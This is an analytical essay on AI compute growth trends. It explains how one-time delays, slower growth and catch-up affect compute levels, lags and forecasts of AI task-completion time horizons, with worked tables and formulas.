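# One-time delays and slower growth in exponential compute trends

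## Compute trends, their growth rates and what counts as a delay

"Compute" means the computing power that AI developers use to train and run models. It has grown very fast and fairly steadily. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 large AI computing systems, reports that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because companies built larger machines. The largest now hold more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Each depends on chips, buildings and grid connections that can arrive late. While a delay of a few months would hardly show in a trend that grew by 5% a year, a six-month delay in one that grows fourfold a year leaves half the compute that the trend implied for that date.

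A missed date can lead to catch-up, a one-time delay or slower growth, and these result in very different amounts of compute a few years later. In catch-up, compute grows faster than its old rate until it returns to its former trend. In a one-time delay, growth resumes at the old rate from a lower level, so compute stays a fixed number of months behind. In slower growth, the growth rate itself drops, so the gap in months keeps lengthening. Telling these cases apart requires some arithmetic, evidence of what happened after earlier delays to chips, power connections and data centers, and a sense of how noisy the measurements are.

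### Growth factors and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor, g, every year. If it starts at C₀, it reaches C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ after t years. With g = 4, one unit becomes 4 after a year, 16 after two and 64 after three. In half a year it grows by a factor of √4 = 2, so it doubles every six months. In general, the doubling time in years is log 2 / log g.

Forecasters also measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The number per year is the base-10 logarithm of g, which is 0.60 for fourfold annual growth. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

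Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g, a straight line with slope log g. This is why people draw compute trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models, chips and data centers, estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 (May 2020) and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 (March 2023), and that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 (July 2025). On a linear chart one meter tall, with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-4 would be about four centimeters from the bottom and GPT-3 little more than half a millimeter. On a logarithmic chart, GPT-4 is 1.8 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, after 2.8 years, and Grok 4 is another 1.4 above GPT-4, after 2.3 years. The lines connecting each model to the next have nearly the same slope, equivalent to growth of about 4.5-fold and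 3.9-fold a year.

On the same chart, a one-time delay shifts the line to the right without changing its slope, while a delay from slower growth makes the line less steep.

### What people count as compute

"Compute" can mean several different quantities, which grow at different rates. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in one training run. New capacity and installed stock measure computing power in operations per second. New capacity is the power of the chips that companies sell or switch on in a period, and installed stock is the power of all the chips in existence or in operation.

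Chips differ greatly in speed, so computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The growth rate depends on the unit. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power shipped doubled, because more of the chips were faster models.

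The table lists the latest growth factors, all of them Epoch AI estimates.

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.70 |
| Training compute, notable models of all kinds | since 2010 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 2023 to 2025 | about 4 | 6 | 0.60 |
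| Anthropic's compute spending, in dollars | November 2026 estimate | 4 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Largest single data center | since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's compute spending, in dollars | November 2026 estimate | 3 | 7.6 | 0.48 |
| Installed stock, worldwide | one year, November 2026 estimate | 2.6 | 8.7 | 0.41 |
| New capacity sold per quarter, worldwide | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 | 0.40 |

Some of these growth rates are too uncertain to quote to two digits. The fivefold rate for frontier models, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still showed in November 2026, has a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, and developers of closed models have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. For notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives a headline figure of 4.4, but the regression behind it, on 428 models, gives 4.7 with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

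Estimates of growth in installed stock have changed the most. In January 2026 Epoch AI put it at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated a tripling, and by November the one-year figure was 2.6. Much of this decline is a delayed effect of the 2023 surge in sales, when new capacity grew about sixfold. Installed stock is the running total of new capacity, so it kept growing faster than sales for some time after sales growth had settled near 2.5-fold a year. By the end of 2025 the total was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 13 million were added that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times that, the stock will end the year at about 2.7 times its starting level, even with no further slowdown in sales growth.

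The total also depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips in use. *AI Chip Sales* counts delivered chips, including some not yet installed, and does not subtract retired ones. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million counted at the end of 2025, about 16 million were in use if the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

Spending needs a different correction, because a dollar buys more computing power each year. Performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If the price Anthropic pays for compute had fallen at the same rate, a fourfold rise in spending would mean a nearly sixfold rise in compute. But its price may well not have fallen that way, because Anthropic mostly rents its chips and rental prices rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026.

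Fourfold growth a year, the standard worked case, is in the upper half of the table. It fits a leading developer well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Fourfold is slightly low for frontier training runs. It is at the bottom of the interval for language models, and in 2024 Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold as the baseline for future growth in training compute. Fourfold is much too high for the world's supply of AI chips. The same formulas apply to a delay in that supply, but with a growth factor near 2.5, which gives smaller effects.

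### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed each chip achieves in practice, times the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the peak speed of the chips 1.41-fold. These medians multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the directly measured trend of 4.2-fold, because many models lack data on at least one factor. The share of peak speed that developers achieve may also have grown, by perhaps 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

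The factors behind compute growth multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes logarithms a fair way to measure each factor's share. By this measure, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training runs for a third and better chips for a little over a quarter. Among the five largest models at any time, more chips accounted for closer to half.

The split matters for delays because different things can hold up each part. A late chip generation holds back speed, and a late building or grid connection holds back the number of chips in one place, but neither delay stops a developer from running the chips it already has for another month. Longer runs also explain much of the gap between growth in training compute and the worldwide figures in the table, though runs cannot keep getting longer forever. Without longer runs, the increases in the number and speed of chips multiply to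 about 2.4-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found the same 2.4-fold growth for the computing power behind frontier runs, and 2.3-fold for the world's stock of Nvidia chips.

A single company can also grow its compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, up from the year before.

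### Late compared with what?

The slip, d, is how late a chip, a site or a whole trend is. Its size depends on the baseline date, and at least three baselines are in common use. The first is the date the company announced. The second is an analyst's forecast, which may draw on evidence the company did not publish. Epoch AI, for example, estimates data center timelines from satellite images, permits and public statements. The third is the date on which the extrapolated trend line reaches a given level. This date is the one that matters for a forecast of total compute, even though nobody has promised it.

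The largest data centers show how far the baselines can diverge. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents on July 1. The trend line through earlier record-holders stood at 880,000 on that day and would reach 1.1 million around the start of September. If the owner had also announced July 1 and then switched the capacity on two months late, the press would have correctly reported a delay, but the record for the largest data center would still have been on trend. In fact, by November 5 Epoch AI put the site at 1.5 million, while the June trend line, extended to that date, stood at about 1.3 million.

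The record can also fall behind its trend when no site is delayed. The next record in Epoch AI's June forecast was Google's Goodnight site, at 2.0 million H100-equivalents on October 1, 2027. The trend line passes that level in early March. Even if Goodnight opened on schedule, the record would be almost seven months behind its trend, because no company had planned a big enough site for the spring. Epoch AI expected the record to return to trend around the end of 2027, when two much larger sites were due.

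Gaps of a month or two mean little because the estimates are imprecise. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its dates to be right within three months, and its capacities within a factor of 1.3, about 80% of the time. On a trend that grows 3.3-fold a year, a factor of 1.3 equals about two and a half months of growth. The growth rate is also uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly perturbed the data and refitted the line 1,000 times, the middle 90% of the annual growth factors ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

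Whether a model counts as late can depend on the growth factor chosen. In 2024 Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to see how well a steady trend would have predicted later models. With Epoch's current estimates, fourfold yearly growth reaches 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by the release of GPT-4, and fivefold growth reaches 2.8 × 10²⁵. Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so it was three months early under fourfold growth and two months late under fivefold growth.

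## A one-time delay: how six months becomes half the compute

Suppose a whole compute trend slips by d years and then continues at its old growth rate. On any later date, compute stands where the trend stood d years earlier. The trend is C(t) = C₀ × g^t, so the late curve is C₀ × g^(t−d). Dividing the late curve by the trend cancels both C₀ and t:

C₀ × g^(t−d) / (C₀ × g^t) = g^(−d)

The share of trend compute that remains after a delay depends only on the annual growth factor, g, and the length of the delay in years, d. That share is g^(−d), so the shortfall is 1 − g^(−d). With fourfold annual growth and a six-month delay, the remaining share is 4^(−0.5) = 1/√4, or one half, because compute doubles every six months at that rate.

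The table shows the share of the trend level that remains after delays of different lengths. The growth factors are Epoch AI's estimates, each for a different quantity.

| Growth factor per year | Quantity with about this growth | 1 month late | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | New capacity sold per quarter, worldwide | 93% | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
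| 3.3 | Largest single data center | 91% | 74% | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 4 | OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 89% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | Training compute, frontier language models | 87% | 67% | 45% | 20% | 4% |

If compute grows fourfold a year, each month of delay removes about 11% of the compute that remains. The first month therefore removes 11% of the compute on the original trend, and the sixth removes only 6%. The growth factor is uncertain, however. For the largest data center, Epoch AI's simulations gave annual factors from 2.3 to 5.1, so a six-month delay could leave anywhere from 66% to 44% of the compute on the original trend.

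The formula can also be used to find the lag from compute's share of its trend value. The lag in years is log(1/share) / log g. If the trend quadruples each year, a developer with 80% of the trend's compute is about two months behind.

The delay between buying chips and installing them provides a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates imply that 80% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was in use if installation takes one quarter, and 60% if it takes two. With g = 3, roughly the growth of the installed stock that year, the formula gives 76% and 58%, which is close given that growth was not perfectly smooth.

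All of this assumes that everything slips together; if only some of the capacity is late, the total falls short by less.

### What stays constant and what grows

After a one-time delay, compute stays at the same share of its trend for as long as the old growth rate lasts, and every later milestone is late by the same amount of time. On the trend, compute reaches a level X after log(X/C₀) / log g years. With a delay of d years, it takes d years longer, whatever X is. A developer that is six months late will reach both ten times and a thousand times its present compute six months late.

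In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses the same property to model AI labs that pause their research on purpose. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and a lab normally spends half of it on making its models more capable. A lab that starts this research a year late has four times as much compute at each stage. It can therefore do the planned research with one eighth of its compute and reach every capability milestone exactly a year late. It has compute to spare because its hardware kept growing during the delay. A lab whose hardware is a year late has no such surplus, but the same factor of four applies, so at any date it has a quarter of the compute it planned.

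Slower growth, by contrast, delays distant milestones more than near ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a case in which OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028. In that case, AI agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach an 80% success rate, a harder milestone, seven years later than they would have without the slowdown.

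The absolute gap does grow after a one-time delay. If compute grows fourfold a year and the delay is six months, the delayed curve is at 50 units when the original trend reaches 100, a gap of 50 units. A year later, the gap is 200 units out of 400, and a year after that, it is 800 out of 1,600. The gap is C₀ × g^t × (1 − g^(−d)), which grows by the factor g every year, just as the trend does.

After the one-time delay, the developer remains six months behind its plan, with half the compute it planned to have at any given time. The number of missing chips still quadruples every year, because planned and actual compute both grow at that rate. The two curves therefore move apart on a linear chart, but they are parallel lines on a logarithmic one. Someone who counts only the missing chips may mistake this for a compounding delay and conclude that the developer is falling further behind schedule.

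A constant absolute gap would mean that the developer was catching up. To stay 50 units behind while the trend rose from 100 to 400 in a year, the developer would have to increase its compute sevenfold, from 50 to 350. Its lag would shrink from six months to just over one month.

Measures of distance and of time can diverge in other ways. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the gap in capability between two countries' AI programs, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up, partly because it learns less from the leader as it gets closer. If both sides pause for two years, the gap in capability does not change, but the time needed to close it falls from 12 months to 5.7 because the follower's compute keeps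 growing during the pause.

### The lag as a function of time

A real lag need not stay constant. The general form replaces the fixed slip d with a lag that can change, D(t):

C(t) = C₀ × g^(t − D(t))

Here t − D(t) is the date when the trend reached C(t), the actual compute at time t. Solving for the lag gives D(t) = t − log(C(t)/C₀) / log g. On a logarithmic chart, the lag is the horizontal distance between the actual curve and the trend line.

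If the lag D changes at a rate of D′ months per month, compute grows by a factor of g^(1 − D′) each year. Compute grows at its old rate when the lag is constant (D′ = 0), stops growing when the lag lengthens by a month every month (D′ = 1), and grows faster than the trend when the lag shrinks (D′ < 0).

After the initial slip, D(t) falls back to zero in catch-up, stays flat in a one-time delay, and keeps rising in slower growth. While a stoppage lasts, D(t) rises in the same way in all three cases, so they look alike until building resumes.

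Actual lags can combine these shapes. The record for the largest data center, for instance, rises in jumps, and its lag grows between them. If the record stays at Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents until the next planned site opens, it will fall below Epoch AI's June trend line in about mid-December 2026. The lag will then grow by a month every month, reaching nine and a half months by the end of September 2027, when the record will be at 39% of its trend.

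The planned openings would then shorten the lag quickly. Goodnight would cut it to just under seven months on October 1, and QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million, would cut it to two and a half months in mid-November. When Meta's Hyperion opens with 3.7 million on January 1, 2028, the lag would be about three and a half months, barely more than the margin of error on the dates.

A lag can also shrink below what was considered normal. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. Suppose all operators cut their installation time from three months to one while the installed stock was tripling every year. Compute in operation would rise from 76% to 91% of the compute sold. Growth would look unusually fast during the change and then return to its old rate.

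### A six-month stop in 2027

Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents on January 1, 2027, and its installed stock has been growing fourfold a year. No new capacity comes online from that day until July 1, when growth resumes at the old rate.

| Date | Months since the stop began | Trend (millions of H100-equivalents) | Actual (millions) | Missing (millions) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
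| January 1, 2027 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| July 1, 2027 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| January 1, 2028 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| January 1, 2029 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

On a logarithmic chart, the actual line is flat for the first half of 2027, then rises parallel to the trend, one doubling below it. On a linear chart, the stop is hard to see by 2029 because a step of 1 million is small beside a stock of 8 million. The gap of 8 million at the right-hand edge stands out more, although the stop ended 18 months earlier.

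The growth rate after July 1 matters as much as the length of the stop. Without the stop, the developer would have added 1 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2027, 2 million in the second half, then 4 million and 8 million in the two halves of 2028. With the stop, it adds none in the first half of 2027, then 1 million, 2 million and 4 million in the next three half-years, because every batch arrives six months later.

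A six-month stop leads to a lasting six-month lag only if it also pushes back the capacity that was due later. If the developer lost only the first batch and all the others arrived on their original dates, it would have 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, against a trend of 4 million, and 15 million at the end of 2028, against 16 million. The lag would shrink to two and a half months and then to about two weeks.

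### The growth needed to catch up

To regain its former trend, the developer must grow faster than fourfold for a time. If it wants to do so within T years of resuming growth, it has to cover the normal growth of g^T and also the factor of g^d that it lost. Spread over T years, this requires an annual growth factor of:

g^(1 + d/T)

In the example, the developer has 1 million H100-equivalents on July 1, 2027, and the trend reaches 8 million a year later, so catching up within a year takes eightfold growth. Catching up within two years takes growth from 1 million to 32 million, or about 5.7-fold a year. Even over three years, it takes about fivefold growth a year. A longer recovery requires less growth each year but keeps the developer below trend for longer.

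OpenAI's fourfold growth in 2024 and 2025 was well below both the eightfold and the 5.7-fold rates. Anthropic's spending on compute has recently grown faster. It reportedly rose to about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third. If the two figures are comparable, spending grew at an annual rate of about elevenfold over that half year, although higher prices account for some of the growth.

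Part of the increase came from capacity that another company had already built. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with enough money can catch up this way, but renting existing capacity doesn't increase the world's total compute.

The world's chip sales, however, have less growth to make up. If new capacity slipped six months behind its 2.5-fold trend, it would need to grow about fourfold to return to that trend within a year, or 3.1-fold a year to return within two. New capacity grew faster than that in the 2023 surge.

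Catching up would cost far more now. If chips keep improving by 49% a year in performance per dollar, spending must rise by about 70% a year for new capacity to grow 2.5-fold, which is also how fast the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure. To catch up within a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold, and to catch up within two, it would have to double each year. Total capital expenditure on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so the worldwide trend seems unlikely to recover within a year unless the delay left finished chips waiting for installation.

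### Compute accumulated over time

The level of compute on a given date leaves out the work that missing chips would have done before then. Adding up computing power over time includes this work. The total is measured in H100-equivalent-years, each the work of one H100-equivalent running for a year. While compute grows exponentially, the total accumulated between two dates is the rise in its level divided by the natural logarithm of g, which is 1.39 for fourfold growth.

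In the 2027 example, the trend implies 0.72 million H100-equivalent-years in the first six months. The developer still has its original million chips' worth of computing power, which delivers 0.5 million. It therefore loses 31% of the planned work over those six months, even though its computing power on July 1 is 50% below trend. The loss is 44% over all of 2027 and 49% over 2027 and 2028 together, so the accumulated shortfall approaches the 50% shortfall in computing power over time.

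After a catch-up, the accumulated total is instead further below plan than the level is. If the developer grows eightfold and regains its trend on July 1, 2028, its level that day is what it had planned. But since the start of 2027 it has accumulated only 3.9 million H100-equivalent-years instead of 5.0 million, a loss of 23%. It can recover the missing 1.2 million only by rising above the trend. If it stays on trend, the loss remains but shrinks to 5% of the accumulated total by July 2029.

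A lab's temporary lag can also matter apart from lost work, because a rival could overtake the lab before it catches up. For this reason, Gan measures a lab's delay in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* by its largest lag at any milestone.

A training run needs a total amount of compute, so a developer whose chips are delayed can partly compensate by training for longer. Suppose it planned a four-month run but has only half the chips on the starting date. It can run those chips for eight months and finish four months late. If it instead waits six months for the full number and then trains for four, it finishes six months late.

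This works only while runs are short. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. A developer that had planned an eight-month run could add only one month, so with half its chips it would get 56% of its planned training compute.

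## Slower growth: how the gap widens and when it overtakes a one-time delay

A developer that meets every date it announces can still fall behind its trend if each year's increase is smaller than it used to be. Let the growth factor drop from g to g′ on some day and stay there. After t years, compute stands at C₀ × g′^t instead of C₀ × g^t, so the remaining share of trend compute is:

(g′/g)^t

If growth falls from fourfold to threefold a year, compute after t years is 0.75^t of what the original trend would have reached, or 75% after one year, 56% after two and 42% after three. This share keeps shrinking for as long as the slower growth lasts, unlike the share left after a one-time delay.

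Setting g^(t−D) equal to g′^t and solving for the lag gives:

D(t) = t × (1 − ln g′ / ln g)

With g = 4 and g′ = 3, log g′ / log g is about 0.79. A year of growth at the slower rate therefore covers what used to take about nine and a half months, and the lag grows by about two and a half months each year.

The share of trend compute depends only on the ratio of the two growth factors, but the lag also depends on how fast the trend was rising. If worldwide new capacity, which has been growing 2.5-fold a year, lost a quarter of its growth factor, it too would be at 75% of trend after a year. Its lag would be 3.8 months instead of 2.5 months, because a slower trend takes longer to grow by the same ratio.

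### Distant milestones slip further

Compute reaches X times its present level after ln X / ln g years on the trend and after ln X / ln g′ years at the lower rate. The delay is the difference:

ln X × (1/ln g′ − 1/ln g)

When growth slows from fourfold to threefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.1 years instead of 1.7, so it comes about 5 months late. A hundredfold increase comes about 10 months late, and a 10,000-fold increase about 21 months late. Training compute rose about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, in a little over five years. With the same slowdown, another 1,600-fold increase would come 17 months late.

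The lag and the milestone delay are easy to confuse. The lag grows by 2.5 months each year, while a milestone slips by 3.1 months for each year away it was on the old trend. The milestone delay is larger because the lag keeps growing during the extra wait, so a milestone that was due in one year arrives after 15.1 months.

### When slower growth becomes the worse of the two

The next table compares two developers that each start with 1 million H100-equivalents and have been growing fourfold a year. One adds no capacity for six months and then resumes fourfold growth. The other slows to threefold growth a year from the first day.

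| Years since the start | Trend (millions) | Six-month delay (millions) | Share of trend | Lag (months) | Threefold growth (millions) | Share of trend | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 6 | 3 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 6 | 9 | 56% | 5 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 | 50% | 6 | 27 | 42% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512 | 50% | 6 | 243 | 24% | 12.5 |

The curves cross when the growing lag equals the fixed one, that is, when t × (1 − ln g′/ln g) = d. Solving for t gives:

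t = d × ln g / (ln g − ln g′)

For these two developers, slower growth overtakes the one-time delay after 2.4 years. If both setbacks began in January 2027, the delayed developer would have less compute until late May 2029, and the slower-growing developer would have less from then on. At that point, each would have about 14 times its starting compute, compared with 28 times on the trend. The slower-growing developer therefore reaches every milestone below that level first, and the delayed developer reaches every higher one first.

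The crossing time is proportional to the length of the delay, so it is 1.2 years for a three-month delay and 4.8 years for a one-year delay. It is also very sensitive to the new growth factor.

| Growth falls from 4 to | Lag added per year (months) | Share of trend after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Overtakes a six-month delay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.2 | 88% | 67% | 51% | 5.2 years |
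| 3 | 2.5 | 75% | 42% | 24% | 2.4 years |
| 2.5 | 4.1 | 63% | 24% | 10% | 1.5 years |

If a forecaster knows the new growth factor only to within 0.5, the crossing could therefore be anywhere from a year and a half to more than five years away. If the growth factor falls only to 3.5, the six-month delay causes a larger loss than the slowdown in any forecast that ends within five years.

The slower-growing developer's compute level falls below the other developer's after 2.4 years, but its early lead keeps its total compute since the start higher until about 3.1 years.

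Growth may also slow gradually. If the logarithm of the annual growth factor fell linearly from ln 4 to ln 3 over two years, the lag by then would be 2.5 months, compared with 5 months if growth had slowed all at once. The lag would overtake a six-month delay after 3.4 years, a year later than with the abrupt slowdown. One event can also cause both a delay and slower growth. A developer that stops for six months and restarts at threefold annual growth is six months behind when it restarts, and falls another 2.5 months behind each year after that.

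### A forecast built on slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues applied the idea to AI capabilities, using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that METR expects the model to complete with a given probability. METR times experts on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is shorter. Neither horizon measures how long a model can work unattended.

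The forecast rests on two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A, so that better algorithms act like extra compute: Y = F(A × C). The second describes research on algorithms, with E the compute that a developer spends on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β makes each further percentage improvement harder to find. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, so algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, everything that drives the time horizon then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

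For the time horizon's growth rate to stay proportional to that of compute, F must also be a power law, meaning that each tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same number. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from history, since compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these conditions, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, also halves that of the time horizon. A fall from fourfold to threefold would stretch the horizon's doubling time from seven months to almost nine, and would put the horizon behind its trend by the same number of months as compute.

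They tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in training compute, so plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. They had 30 data points, with most of the horizons estimated from benchmark scores. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after each combination of family and benchmark was given its own intercept.

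The points flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size, whereas the models METR measured probably kept that ratio steadier. Replacing actual compute with the compute an efficient run would have needed for the same result raised the R² to 0.949. The fitted slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute with unchanged algorithms gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Two model families are weak evidence for a law that has to hold through the 2030s, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive either.

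The slowdown projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, as *The Information* reported it in September 2025, and assumes that computing power per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. After 2030, it holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate. All later projections therefore depend on the last year of a company's five-year plan, including the delay of month-long tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

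Week-long tasks at 50% come two years late, while month-long tasks at 80% come seven years late. Growth slows in about 2028. Milestones due before then are not delayed, and later ones are delayed in proportion to how much growth they still needed at that point. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to grow to reach the same task length. At 50%, the delay increases from two years for week-long tasks to four years for month-long tasks. A work month is about four work weeks, so the time horizon must double twice between these milestones, which took around 14 months on the old trend. Allowing for dates rounded to whole years, the extra two years suggest that the modeled time horizon grows at roughly a third to a half of its old rate, a much sharper drop than one from fourfold to threefold growth.

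If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are even longer. A curve fits the data better than a straight line (R² = 0.972), and with the curve, the week-long milestone comes seven years late instead of two.

### Can research labor replace compute?

In the main model, compute is the only input to research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers in an appendix, using weights that earlier work had estimated for OpenAI and assuming that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the calculation keeps staff growth at 1.6-fold even when compute slows, so it does not show that labor hardly matters.

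By the same equation, if compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold, research labor would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend. No laboratory can hire at that rate for long. AI systems that do research might supply the labor, but the model excludes this possibility by assuming no "software-only" acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research without a matching increase in compute.

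That assumption looks much weaker than it did in 2025. Between August and October 2026, METR studied research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

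Even if the finding is correct, compute still matters. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backward from the doubled pace to estimate how much labor must have sped up. Algorithms are only one part of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if labor and experimental compute matter about equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra puts the labor speed-up needed by now at around ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff report informally.

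If AI labor can substitute for human labor in the equation, a tenfold rise within a year would far exceed the 2.9-fold needed to offset a fall to threefold compute growth. But the offset lasts only while labor keeps multiplying, so a one-time jump would not be enough. Anthropic's acceleration also happened while its compute was growing fast, so it doesn't show how research would fare under a compute slowdown. I take it as evidence that strict proportionality overstates the delays, not that they vanish.

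### Spending plans since the 2025 forecast

OpenAI has repeatedly revised its compute spending plans. In February 2026, it told investors it was targeting about $600 billion by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a 25% increase. A company presentation from the same month listed about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, but *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) cautions that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and may not match the February category.

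Growth can still slow under a larger five-year total. If spending tripled every year, a total of $856 billion would imply only $7 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent more than that in a single quarter of 2026, and OpenAI began the year with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, so OpenAI's real spending must be several times higher and its planned growth lower. If it spent an assumed $30 billion in 2026, spending would slightly less than double each year. If chips also kept improving by 49% a year in performance per dollar, compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year. The plan therefore still includes a slowdown, though perhaps a milder one than in the 2025 forecast, and OpenAI may raise the plan again.

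### Time horizons since the 2025 forecast

Measured time horizons have moved much more. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task suite and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. By March, Cotra (2026) had revised a forecast made in January, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The older trend had implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's results as a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

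On the seven-month trend, week-long tasks were due in late 2027 or 2028 and month-long tasks in 2029. Week-long tasks arrived at least about a year early. Two more doublings from a work week in November 2026 would bring month-long tasks by mid-2027 at the recent pace, or by early 2028 at the old one. In either case, month-long tasks would arrive at or before the start of the modeled slowdown, so the slowdown could hardly delay them. The faster pace is also a problem for the proportional model. Under that model, halving the doubling time would have required compute growth to rise from fourfold to about fifteenfold a year, but OpenAI's capacity grew only about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025.

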